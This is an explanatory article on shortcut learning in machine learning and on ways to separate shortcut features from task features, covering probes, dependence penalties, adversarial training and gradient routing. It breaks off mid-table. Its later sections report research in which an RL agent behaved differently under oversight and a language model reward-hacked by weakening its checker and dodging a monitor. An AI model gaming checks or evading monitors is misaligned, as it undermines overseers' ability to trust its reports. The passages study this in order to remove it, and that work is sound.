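# Separating shortcut features from task features: subspace and task decomposition in machine learning

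## What is a shortcut, and what would it mean to separate it from the task?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a pattern that lets a model give right answers on its training data without solving the intended problem. For example, some hospitals place a small metal token in their X-ray scans. If pneumonia is more common at one of those hospitals, a network can predict pneumonia from the token, but its predictions go wrong on scans from elsewhere. This failure is also called spurious correlation, confounding, or "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that appeared to understand human language but relied on the faces of his questioners.

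The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a shortcut. A task maps input features to a target, and some of those features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between any other input feature and the target is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The scenery in a photograph of a bird is irrelevant if the task is to name the bird, but it is the main evidence if the task is to name the habitat, so the pixels alone can't determine whether a feature is relevant.

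A *shortcut feature* predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside it. A *core feature* determines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change.

### Waterbirds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The core feature is the kind of bird, and the shortcut feature is the background. They started from a collection of bird photographs labeled by species, with masks marking which pixels belong to the bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl (such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards) "waterbirds" and all other birds "landbirds", then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background and 5%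 on the other. In the test set, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). The last column shows how a classifier would perform if it used only the background.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | always right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | always wrong |
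| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | always right |

This classifier gets 4,555 of 4,795 images (95%) right on the training mix and 2,897 of 5,794 (50%) right on the balanced test set. It gets 5% right on an *inverted test set*, where 95% of birds stand on the wrong background. Its accuracy is the share of images in which the background matches the bird.

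A classifier that uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group scores 90% on all three mixes. On data like the training data, it scores five points lower than the background classifier, so anyone who used such data to choose between the two would wrongly choose the background classifier.

Average accuracy hides the problem, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model classifies worst. For the background-only classifier this is 0%, however common each combination is. Sagawa and colleagues used *ordinary training* on a ResNet-50, a common image network, meaning they minimised its average error with no measure against shortcuts. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average (with the groups weighted as in the training data) but 60.0% on the worst group. It was perfect on every group of training images, including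 the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning enough from them to classify new ones reliably.

Some of the dataset's labels were wrong, and later work such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version. The 2019 figures use the original labels.

### Why training settles on the background

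The ordinary training loss has no term that penalises a network for using the background, so the network can learn this shortcut. That doesn't explain why it would rely on the background when the bird is the better predictor.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, answered this by pulling apart two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary them independently, they generated data from two hidden numbers, a core value z_c and a shortcut value z_s, each of which matches the label's sign with a chosen probability. They then embedded both in a 100-dimensional input:

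x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and each α sets the magnitude of its feature in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger without making it more informative.

Some use of the shortcut is legitimate in this setup, since both features carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how far a trained network's reliance on the shortcut exceeded that of the statistically optimal classifier. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive than the other. Linear models showed almost none of this excess reliance. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it, and adding depth increased it.

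They also derived the effect mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. With ReLU activations (a standard nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero), such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and class separation, which rises with predictivity. A feature with half the separation of another therefore has more influence if it is amplified more than twice as much. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth-order derivative, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

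Backgrounds are easy for a model to pick up because they fill most of the picture. The same team trained a smaller ResNet on images from Waterbirds and measured its accuracy on images whose background didn't match the bird. As the background became more predictive of the label in training, this accuracy fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. It rose again when the team enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

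How strongly a network relies on a shortcut probably depends on how it is trained as well as on its architecture. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, followed networks through training on handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the correct answer. The networks learned colour almost at once and shape only later. Smaller training batches, which make the updates noisier, weakened the reliance on colour, while noise added to the images strengthened it. The accompanying theory makes the strong assumption that separate subnetworks for the two features have already formed, but the experiments suggest that training matters even without the theory.

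### Directions in a representation

Methods for separating a shortcut from a task usually work on the *representation*, the vector of numbers that a network computes from an input before its final decision layer. In a ResNet-50 that vector has 2,048 entries, but an example with two is enough to show the idea.

Each image can be represented as a point on a plane. The horizontal coordinate is −1 for a landbird and +1 for a waterbird, and the vertical coordinate is −1 for a land background and +1 for a water background. The four groups lie at the corners of a square. Most ordinary training images fall at the bottom left and top right, with a few at the other two corners. Each axis is a *subspace*, a general term for a set of directions, or a block of coordinates, within the representation. A representation is *disentangled* if it carries different factors of the input in different subspaces,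 as this one does.

The final layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and checks its sign. Suppose training has produced the score

horizontal + 3 × vertical,

with positive scores meaning "waterbird". The two crowded corners come out right, at −4 and +4. A waterbird on land sits at (1, −1) and scores −2, so the classifier calls it a landbird.

*Orthogonal projection* is the simplest fix. It moves every point perpendicularly onto the horizontal axis, so (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If v is a unit vector along the background direction, the projection replaces a representation h with h − (v·h)v. The same final layer now gives the waterbird on land a score of +1, which is correct. Every image has the same vertical position after the projection, so no later layer can recover the background.

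The drawing is simpler than a real network. Its two directions are at right angles, but in a real network they may not be, and then removing the background would also remove some of the bird. A concept also usually spans more than one direction.

Researchers usually find the direction v with a *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. One freezes the network, collects its representations and trains a separate linear classifier to predict some property from them. The probe does not affect the network, and Alain and Bengio compared it to a thermometer. If a probe for "water or land" does well on held-out images, then a linear classifier can predict the background from the representations. In the graph-paper example, a probe would find the vertical axis and score 100%.

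Probes can also take shortcuts. A probe for bird type, trained on the original Waterbirds mix, could reach 95% accuracy by using the background. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, lists as one weakness of probing that the probe may detect something that merely correlates with the target property. Training the probe on balanced groups removes the background shortcut.

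### Encoded and used

In the graph paper example, a second classifier whose score is the horizontal position alone gets every corner right. Its representation is identical to the faulty classifier's, so a probe for the background scores 100% on both, although only the faulty one uses the shortcut.

A feature is *encoded* if it can be read from the model's representation, and *used* if changing it changes the prediction. A claim to have separated a shortcut from a task may be about what the model encodes or what it uses, and evidence for one kind of claim is weak evidence for the other.

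The gap shows up in real networks. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same kinds of bird against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network had learned the core feature, but the background had more influence on its predictions when both were present.

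That result has limits. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, before it was trained on the waterbird images. *Freeze then Train* (2022) found that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut, and that otherwise the learned features can be worse than the ones the network started with. Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy was to retrain only the final layer on balanced data, but Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on images that included medical ones and found that the retrained models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

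Conversely, a shortcut can be encoded and do little harm. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, then tested whether the patient's age could be predicted from the representation. The average error was about 12 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age. They then trained many versions that encoded age to different degrees, some on data where age and disease were correlated and some on data where they were not. Networks from both groups included some that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe would not have distinguished them. Among these, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for networks trained on the uncorrelated data and 47% for those trained on the correlated data.

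Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, an early language model. It trained a probe for a grammatical property, projected out the directions the probe relied on, and repeated the process until no linear probe could beat guessing. It then checked whether BERT's word predictions got worse. Removing part-of-speech information took 264 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing 264 random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could also identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable relation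 to how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a small study of a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, points to the same conclusion. The study took a probe that reads truthfulness from the model and broke its direction down into many narrower features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, while deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. The study covers only one model and one task, but the probe was good by the usual standard.

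### Two ways to separate them

One family of methods splits the network's representation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes a version in which the network outputs a vector with two blocks, z₁ and z₂. One final layer predicts the disease from z₁, and another predicts the known shortcut, such as the patient's sex, from z₂. Training adds a *dependence penalty*, a term that grows with the statistical dependence between the blocks. This is meant to confine the shortcut to z₂, which the disease prediction does not use. *Concept erasure* has the same aim, but it edits the representation after training so that a chosen concept can no longer be predicted from it. A simpler alternative to both is *rebalancing*, which resamples the training data until the label and the shortcut are no longer correlated.

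The other family splits the task. A *concept bottleneck* model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as webbed feet or a hooked bill, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The second stage doesn't take the picture as input, so if "water in the background" is not on the list of concepts, the background can affect the label only through the concepts that are. It may still do so, because nothing in the design stops the first stage from predicting webbed feet whenever the picture contains a lake. A related failure is the *reasoning shortcut*, in which a model misinterprets the intermediate concepts but still gets the right final answers in training.

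## How is a network trained to keep a labelled shortcut in its own subspace?

Training a network with separate blocks for the task and the shortcut requires both labels for every image, such as the disease and the patient's sex for a chest X-ray. The *encoder*, meaning every layer before the final decision, turns the image x into the two blocks:

f(x) = z = (z₁, z₂)

Each block feeds only its own final linear layer, or *head*: z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the patient's sex. Training minimises

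L = ½ (L_task + L_shortcut) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

L_task and L_shortcut are cross-entropy losses, which are small when a head gives high probability to the right answer. D is the dependence penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to the two prediction losses.

L_task is the only term that trains z₁ to carry information about the disease.

Without L_shortcut, the encoder can bring the penalty to zero by producing the same z₂ for every image. A constant is independent of everything, so z₁ could still carry the patient's sex. L_shortcut prevents this because the shortcut head can't predict sex from a constant. Training z₂ to predict sex also lets the penalty remove information about sex from z₁, because if z₂ determines the patient's sex and z₁ is independent of z₂, then z₁ contains no information about sex. If z₂ predicts sex imperfectly, some of that information can stay in z₁ without raising the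 penalty.

Without D, the two heads use separate blocks, but nothing keeps the shortcut out of z₁. To measure how much gets in, Müller and Berens trained the split network on X-rays in which the patient's sex pointed to the right diagnosis 95% of the time. They then predicted both labels from each block on test images without this correlation, using a nearest-neighbour classifier that labels an image by the 30 most similar ones. Guessing would score 50%. With no penalty, the classifier recovered the patient's sex from z₁ with 85% accuracy and the disease with only 68%. Splitting the vector therefore does very little by itself, and most of the separation has to come from the penalty.

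If λ is too large, the network minimizes the loss by making z₁ useless for the diagnosis, because a block that carries no information is independent of any other block.

### Distance correlation

One choice for D is *distance correlation*. For a batch of N images, one computes the distance between every pair of images in z₁, and again in z₂. Each set of distances forms an N × N table. Subtracting the row and column means from every entry and adding back the overall mean gives the centred tables A and B. Then

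dCov(z₁, z₂) = √( (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ )

dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √( dCov(z₁, z₁) · dCov(z₂, z₂) )

The result is large when images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. The division puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ordinary correlation would be a poor penalty because it misses many kinds of dependence. If z₁ is a number distributed symmetrically around zero and z₂ is its square, their correlation is zero, although z₁ completely determines z₂. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008) showed that, for all distributions with finite means, distance correlation is zero only if the two vectors are independent. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) explains that this is because distance covariance measures the difference between the vectors' joint characteristic function and the product of their separate characteristic functions, which is zero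 only under independence.

In the square of bird types and backgrounds, the distance correlation between the two axes is 0 if the four corners hold equal numbers of images. If the two matching corners hold 47.5% of the images each and the other two hold 2.5% each, the distance correlation rises to 0.9, although the axes are the same. The penalty therefore conflicts with the labels when the labels are correlated.

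This probably explains much of what Müller and Berens found. With the distance correlation penalty, they could predict sex from z₁ with 76% accuracy, down from 85% without it. When they also rebalanced the data, accuracy fell to 54%, compared with 67% for rebalancing alone. Small batches may have contributed, since on average only two or three of the 50 X-rays in a batch broke the correlation.

### Mutual information, estimated by a second network

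*Mutual information* measures how far the joint distribution of the blocks is from what it would be if they were independent:

MI(z₁, z₂) = D_KL( P(z₁, z₂) ‖ P(z₁) P(z₂) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Mutual information is also zero only under independence, but the formula requires probability densities that nobody knows for the output of a neural network. Belghazi and colleagues got round this in *MINE* (2018), short for mutual information neural estimation, by using a lower bound that needs only samples:

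MI(z₁, z₂) ≥ E_joint[ T(z₁, z₂) ] − log E_product[ exp T(z₁, z₂) ]

T is a small extra network that takes a pair of blocks and returns a number. The first average uses real pairs, in which both blocks come from the same image. The second uses pairs made by shuffling the batch, so that z₁ and z₂ come from different images. Training adjusts T to maximize the right-hand side. T can learn to give real pairs higher numbers than shuffled ones if the blocks are dependent. If they are independent, both kinds of pair have the same distribution, and no T can raise the bound above zero.

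T maximises the lower bound while the encoder minimises it, but reducing a lower bound doesn't necessarily reduce the quantity it bounds. A low value could mean that the blocks are independent or that T is badly trained. Müller and Berens therefore trained T on many further batches after every encoder update. With this penalty, they could predict sex from z₁ with only 52% accuracy, even without rebalancing. Training with this penalty took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 14 for distance correlation, and 501 minutes on a smaller dataset of handwritten digits, compared with 6.

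### Maximum mean discrepancy does not measure dependence

The last of the three penalties in that benchmark is *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It uses a kernel k, a function that returns the similarity of two points. A common choice is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between them, so that identical points have similarity 1 and distant points have similarity near 0. Applied to the two blocks, the penalty is

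MMD(z₁, z₂) = E[k(z₁, z₁′)] + E[k(z₂, z₂′)] − 2 E[k(z₁, z₂′)]

A prime marks a block from another, randomly chosen image. The formula therefore compares the distribution of z₁ values with the distribution of z₂ values. It does not depend on which z₁ and z₂ came from the same image, so shuffling the z₂ blocks among the images would leave it unchanged.

This penalty is unsuitable for separating the two blocks because it can be zero even when they are fully dependent. If the encoder writes the same numbers into both blocks, so that z₁ = z₂ for every image, all three expectations are equal and the penalty is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 times their common value.

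In the batch formula that Müller and Berens used, only N of the N² cross-comparisons are between the two blocks of the same image. These N comparisons have a minus sign, so similar blocks make the penalty slightly smaller.

A kernel can measure dependence if one compares the right distributions. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion*, or HSIC, is the MMD between the joint distribution of the two blocks and the product of their separate distributions, as *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) sets out. Its kernel compares one pair of blocks with another by multiplying the similarity of the z₁ blocks by the similarity of the z₂ blocks. In the notation of *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016), with the distance squared here to match the MMD formula above,

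HSIC(z₁, z₂) = ‖ μ_joint − μ_z₁ μ_z₂ ‖²

Each μ summarizes one distribution by averaging the kernel over it. With a Gaussian kernel like the one above, HSIC is zero only if the blocks are independent.

The table compares the measures on a small example in which each block is a single number that takes two values equally often. In the first two columns, these values are −1 and +1. In the last column, the blocks are independent, but z₂ takes the values 9 and 11 instead.

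| Measure | Independent blocks | Identical blocks | Independent blocks, z₂ shifted by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information (in nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| HSIC | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| MMD between z₁ and z₂ | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |

MMD gives the wrong answer in both of the last two columns because it doesn't penalise two blocks that are perfect copies, but does penalise independent blocks for lying in different places.

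The experiments fit this reading. With MMD as the penalty, Müller and Berens could still predict sex from z₁ with 82% accuracy, only slightly below the 85% without a penalty. On rebalanced digit images, where the shortcut was line thickness, adding MMD raised the accuracy of predicting thickness from z₁ from 84% to 98%. They suggest that kernel-based measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. But *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proved that distance covariance is an instance of the kernel-based measure HSIC, and distance correlation did well on the same rebalanced data, so the use of a kernel is unlikely to be the problem.

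MMD would be a sensible penalty if it compared the distribution of z₁ in male patients with its distribution in female patients. For a shortcut with two values, these distributions match only if z₁ is independent of the shortcut.

### Gradient reversal

Adversarial training drops the split. There is one shared vector z, and both heads receive all of it. The aim is for the task head to succeed while the shortcut head, now called the *adversary*, does no better than guessing. The encoder and the task head minimise

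L_task − λ L_shortcut

while the adversary minimises L_shortcut. The minus sign means that the encoder lowers its loss by making the adversary's predictions worse.

A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary lets one ordinary training run do both. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), where the aim was to train a classifier on labelled images from one source and use it on unlabelled images from another. In the forward direction the layer passes z on unchanged. In the backward direction it multiplies the gradient by −λ:

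forward: R(z) = z  backward: dR/dz = −λ I

The adversary's weights come after the reversal layer, so they receive the normal gradient and the adversary gets better at predicting the shortcut. The encoder's weights come before it, so they receive the reversed gradient, which changes z to make the shortcut harder to predict. Without the reversal, the update to the encoder would make the shortcut easier to predict.

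*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the end point as a saddle point, where neither the encoder nor the adversary can lower its loss by changing alone. The argument that this removes the shortcut assumes that the adversary is always the best possible predictor for the current z, so if it does no better than guessing, z no longer contains the information. A real adversary is one particular classifier, still in training, and z may contain information that this classifier has not learned to extract. Müller and Berens could still predict the patient's sex from z with 69% accuracy after adversarial training.

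Successful adversarial training discards the shortcut, whereas a split network keeps it in z₂, where one can inspect it or use it for another purpose.

### Choosing which examples train which features

Discarding the context is sometimes a mistake. A kitchen is good evidence for a microwave, and a classifier that ignores it will miss some microwaves that are small or badly lit. In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to recognise an object without the things that usually appear with it, and still benefit from them when they are present. They did this by controlling which training images update which features, without a dependence penalty.

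Singh and colleagues mainly used COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday photographs, each with a list of the things in it. Its training images include 2,209 in which skis appear with a person and 29 in which they appear without one. To find such pairs automatically, Singh and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and divided its average predicted probability for an object when a companion was present by the average when the companion was absent. Among pairs that occurred together often enough, they kept the 20 with the highest ratios. The shortcut needs no extra labelling here, because the lists already include "person".

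They then divided the final representation x at random into two halves, x_o and x_s, so that the score for each category became

ŷ = W_oᵀ x_o + W_sᵀ x_s

Most images train both halves in the usual way. When skis appear without a person, training replaces the values in x_s with their average over the last ten batches and lets no gradient flow through W_s, so the network can reduce its error on that image only through x_o. Because such images are rare, they also get a larger weight in the loss, equal to the square root of the ratio of images with the companion to images without it. For skis this is √(2,209/29), or about 8.7.

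Singh and colleagues describe W_o as learned only from images without the usual companion, but under their training rule, images with the companion update both halves. For skis, x_s learns only from images that include a person, while x_o learns from images with and without one. The design doesn't prevent x_o from carrying information about people, and the classifier uses both halves for every image at test time.

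The method raised mean average precision (a ranking score out of 100) from 24.5 to 28.8 on objects without their usual companion, and barely changed it on objects with their companion, from 66.2 to 66.0. Giving the rare images ten times the weight, with no split, scored higher on them (30.4) but reduced the score on the common ones to 60.8. The split therefore has the advantage of preserving performance where the context helps.

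Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the method from scratch because no code was available. They found gains on three of the four datasets and a drop on Animals with Attributes, where the original had reported a small gain. After removing the extra weight on rare images, they concluded that this weighting was central to the method's performance, so the split alone explains only part of it. Some of the category scores also rest on little data. For example, they counted only nine test images that contain skis without a person.

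### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turned the idea of choosing which data trains which part into a general method. Ordinary backpropagation works out how each part of the network should change by passing derivatives backward along its connections. Gradient routing multiplies the derivative on each connection by a weight that depends on the training example. A weight of 1 leaves it alone, and a weight of 0 stops that example from training whatever lies behind the connection. In code, one replaces a layer's output a with

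m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where m is the mask for the current example and "stop" keeps the value but blocks the gradient. The expression always equals a, so the network's predictions during training are the same with or without the mask. In Singh's method, by contrast, the suppressed half also takes different values.

In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them. Digits 0–4 could train only the top 16 numbers and digits 5–9 only the bottom 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate decoder to redraw every digit from the bottom half alone. It succeeded on 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a strong separation, because even a network trained only on one set of digits normally learns features that can redraw the other set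 too.

Cloud and colleagues' gridworld experiment is closer to a shortcut. An agent had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the reward distinguished the two in only some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under oversight. With ordinary reward training, the agent avoided the ghost under oversight and went to nearby ghosts otherwise. Cloud and colleagues used the labelled episodes to train separate diamond and ghost modules, then kept only the diamond module. With oversight at 5% of squares, this agent performed about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much oversight.

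Labels on part of the data were enough because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. They propose that training on labelled examples builds useful features in the chosen region, and that these features are also active on similar unlabelled examples, where they reduce the error and leave less for the rest of the network to learn. A dependence penalty has no comparable mechanism for images without a shortcut label.

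Later work has mostly used routing to remove knowledge from language models. The 2024 method blocked gradients at a layer's output, which disturbed the training of earlier layers and still let some unwanted updates through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead blocked updates to the parameters themselves. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, then deleted the part reserved for Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, this removed more of the model's Spanish than either the 2024 method or filtering out the labelled text, but it harmed the model's English more than filtering did. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extended the approach to several removable modules in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and also found that the advantage over filtering was clearest when labels were incomplete.

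In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to *reward hacking*, which resembles a shortcut: a model earns a high score from an automatic grader without doing the task. They froze a language model and added two sets of new neurons, one permanent and one removable. A monitor checked each attempt for hacking. Attempts that it flagged could update only the removable neurons, while all other attempts updated both sets. Some extra training on a separate set of coding problems used only the permanent neurons.

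In the main test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target value and return both its solution and the code that checked it. The monitor could detect only one trick, which was replacing the check with one that always passes. Penalising flagged attempts eliminated that trick, but the model learned to delete a rule from the check instead, and did so in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts before the removable neurons were deleted and in almost none afterward. Its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the task where hacking was impossible. When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both sets of neurons and then deleted one set, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so the routing was necessary.

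This result is weaker evidence for absorption than it appears. The model learned the detectable trick early, and training then gave it little pressure to learn others, so there were few undetected hacks to absorb. Six toy environments provide a better test, because undetected hacks kept occurring during training in some of them. In one, the model received a bonus for saying that a banana is "actually" or "indeed" yellow, and the monitor missed "indeed". Deleting the removable neurons reduced both kinds of hack, although the permanent neurons had also received some training with a penalty on flagged answers. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak. They also chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, and they report that routing often lowers task performance somewhat, possibly because the deleted neurons contain useful features.

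## What goes wrong when the task and the shortcut are correlated?

When the task and shortcut labels are correlated in the training data, no network can make the task block z₁ and the shortcut block z₂ independent while each contains all the information about its own label. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol et al., 2021) proves this and proposes a weaker condition that avoids the conflict.

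Call the task attribute s₁ and the shortcut attribute s₂. The entropy H(s) of an attribute is the amount of information it takes to determine it, and I(·;·) is mutual information. Proposition 3.1 of the paper is then:

if I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then I(z_k; s_k) < H(s_k) for at least one k

In words, if the attributes are dependent and the blocks are independent, at least one block lacks some information about its own attribute.

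The published proof has many steps, but a shorter argument works. Suppose the type of bird were a function of z₁ and the background a function of z₂. Functions of independent variables are independent, so bird type and background would be independent, which contradicts the premise that they are correlated.

Making the blocks independent can cause many errors when the labels are correlated. In a dataset with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and 95% of each on the matching background, the bird and background labels share 0.71 bits of information, out of 1 bit each. If the blocks are independent and each predicts its two classes equally often, the predicted bird and background will mismatch on half of the images. Only 5% of the images are actually mismatched, so at least one of the two predictions is wrong on at least 45% of all images.

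### An example with two noisy measurements

Funke and colleagues also worked through a linear example in which one can calculate everything exactly. Two attributes are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8 in training and 0 at test. The model receives each of them with independent noise added:

x₁ = s₁ + n₁  x₂ = s₂ + n₂

The paper prints a noise variance of 0.01, but a variance of 0.1 reproduces its results. For an estimate ŝ₁ = a x₁ + b x₂, the expected squared error at correlation ρ is

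(1 − a)² + b² − 2ρ(1 − a)b + 0.1(a² + b²)

The share of variance explained is 1 minus this error. The estimate of s₂ mirrors that of s₁ and has the same error.

| Training objective | Estimate of s₁ | Variance explained in training (correlation 0.8) | Variance explained at test (correlation 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Squared error, with independent blocks | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
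| Squared error, with conditionally independent blocks | 0.91x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

A model trained with squared error alone gives x₂ a small positive weight when it estimates s₁. Because x₁ is noisy and s₂ is usually close to s₁, x₂ provides extra information about s₁. At test time x₂ no longer helps, so accuracy drops. Without noise, the model would give x₂ no weight because x₁ would already equal s₁.

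Requiring independence makes things worse. For normally distributed variables like these, independence is the same as zero correlation. Because x₁ and x₂ are positively correlated, the model has to subtract part of each from the other, which removes some of s₁ along with s₂ and makes the fit poor even on the training data. The estimate also still depends on the other attribute, with a weight on x₂ of −0.46, more than three times as large as before and with the opposite sign.

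### Independence within each value of an attribute

The remedy in the last row of the table is to require independence only among examples that share the same value of an attribute. *Conditional mutual information* measures the dependence that remains among such examples:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = E_s₁ [ D_KL( P(z₁, z₂ | s₁) ‖ P(z₁ | s₁) P(z₂ | s₁) ) ]

Funke and colleagues illustrate this with chocolate and Nobel Prizes. Countries that eat more chocolate per person also have more laureates per person, but wealth explains much of this, so the dependence is weaker among countries of similar wealth.

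The same idea works for the birds. Among waterbirds, 95% are over water, but if z₁ carries only the type of bird, it has the same value for all of them and can't depend on the background. If some of the background leaks into z₁, then z₁ varies with the background even among waterbirds, and the conditional mutual information rises. Conditioning on the background instead detects bird type leaking into z₂. The correlation between the two labels doesn't raise the penalty in either case, because one label is held constant.

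This argument assumes that the correlation comes from a common cause, such as the places where photographers work. The only legitimate link between the blocks then runs from z₁ to s₁, through the common cause to s₂, and then to z₂. Fixing either s₁ or s₂ breaks this chain, so any remaining dependence between the blocks is a leak.

In the linear example, the two conditions leave only the right solution. Let z₁ = a x₁ + b x₂ and z₂ = c x₁ + d x₂. Given s₁, x₁ and x₂ are independent, with variances of 0.1 (the noise in x₁) and 0.46. The covariance of the blocks is therefore 0.1ac + 0.46bd given s₁ and, by symmetry, 0.46ac + 0.1bd given s₂. Both are zero only if ac = 0 and bd = 0, so each measurement can enter only one block.

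The paper's solution uses x₁ as the estimate of s₁, which explains 90.0% of the variance. Reaching the reported 90.9% requires shrinking the estimate to 0.91x₁ to allow for the noise. Both estimates give x₂ no weight, so their error doesn't depend on the correlation. Ignoring x₂ lowers the explained variance by one percentage point on the training data, where x₂ was informative.

### Shuffling within a label value

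Neural networks have no such closed-form solution, so Funke and colleagues used an adversary. For each attribute and each of its values, training does the following:

1. Select the images in the batch that have this value, for example all the waterbirds.
2. Keep their blocks as real pairs (z₁, z₂).
3. Make false pairs by shuffling z₂ among these images only.
4. Train a discriminator, which also receives the attribute's value, to distinguish real pairs from false ones.
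5. Train the encoder to make the discriminator fail, and to predict both attributes correctly.

If the discriminator can't do better than guessing, the blocks are probably independent within each value. The mutual information penalty described earlier shuffles the whole batch instead, so its false pairs contain far more waterbirds on land than the real pairs do. A discriminator can detect that difference even when the representation is perfectly separated.

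The first test of this procedure on images used pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, with grey patches covering parts of them. A partly covered 8 can look like a 3, so a network can use the other digit as a clue when the two usually match. Networks trained with the plain loss or with full independence did worse when the correlation changed at test, while conditional independence kept accuracy much steadier. When the patches covered little of the digits, the plain loss already did well, so correlated labels seem to do the most harm when the core feature is hard to read.

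The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Funke and colleagues chose training images in which most men smiled and most women didn't, with a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the error rates on held-out images. Its last column is the simple average of the other four.

| Training objective | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) | Average |
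|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% | 22.8% |
| Full independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% | 22.3% |
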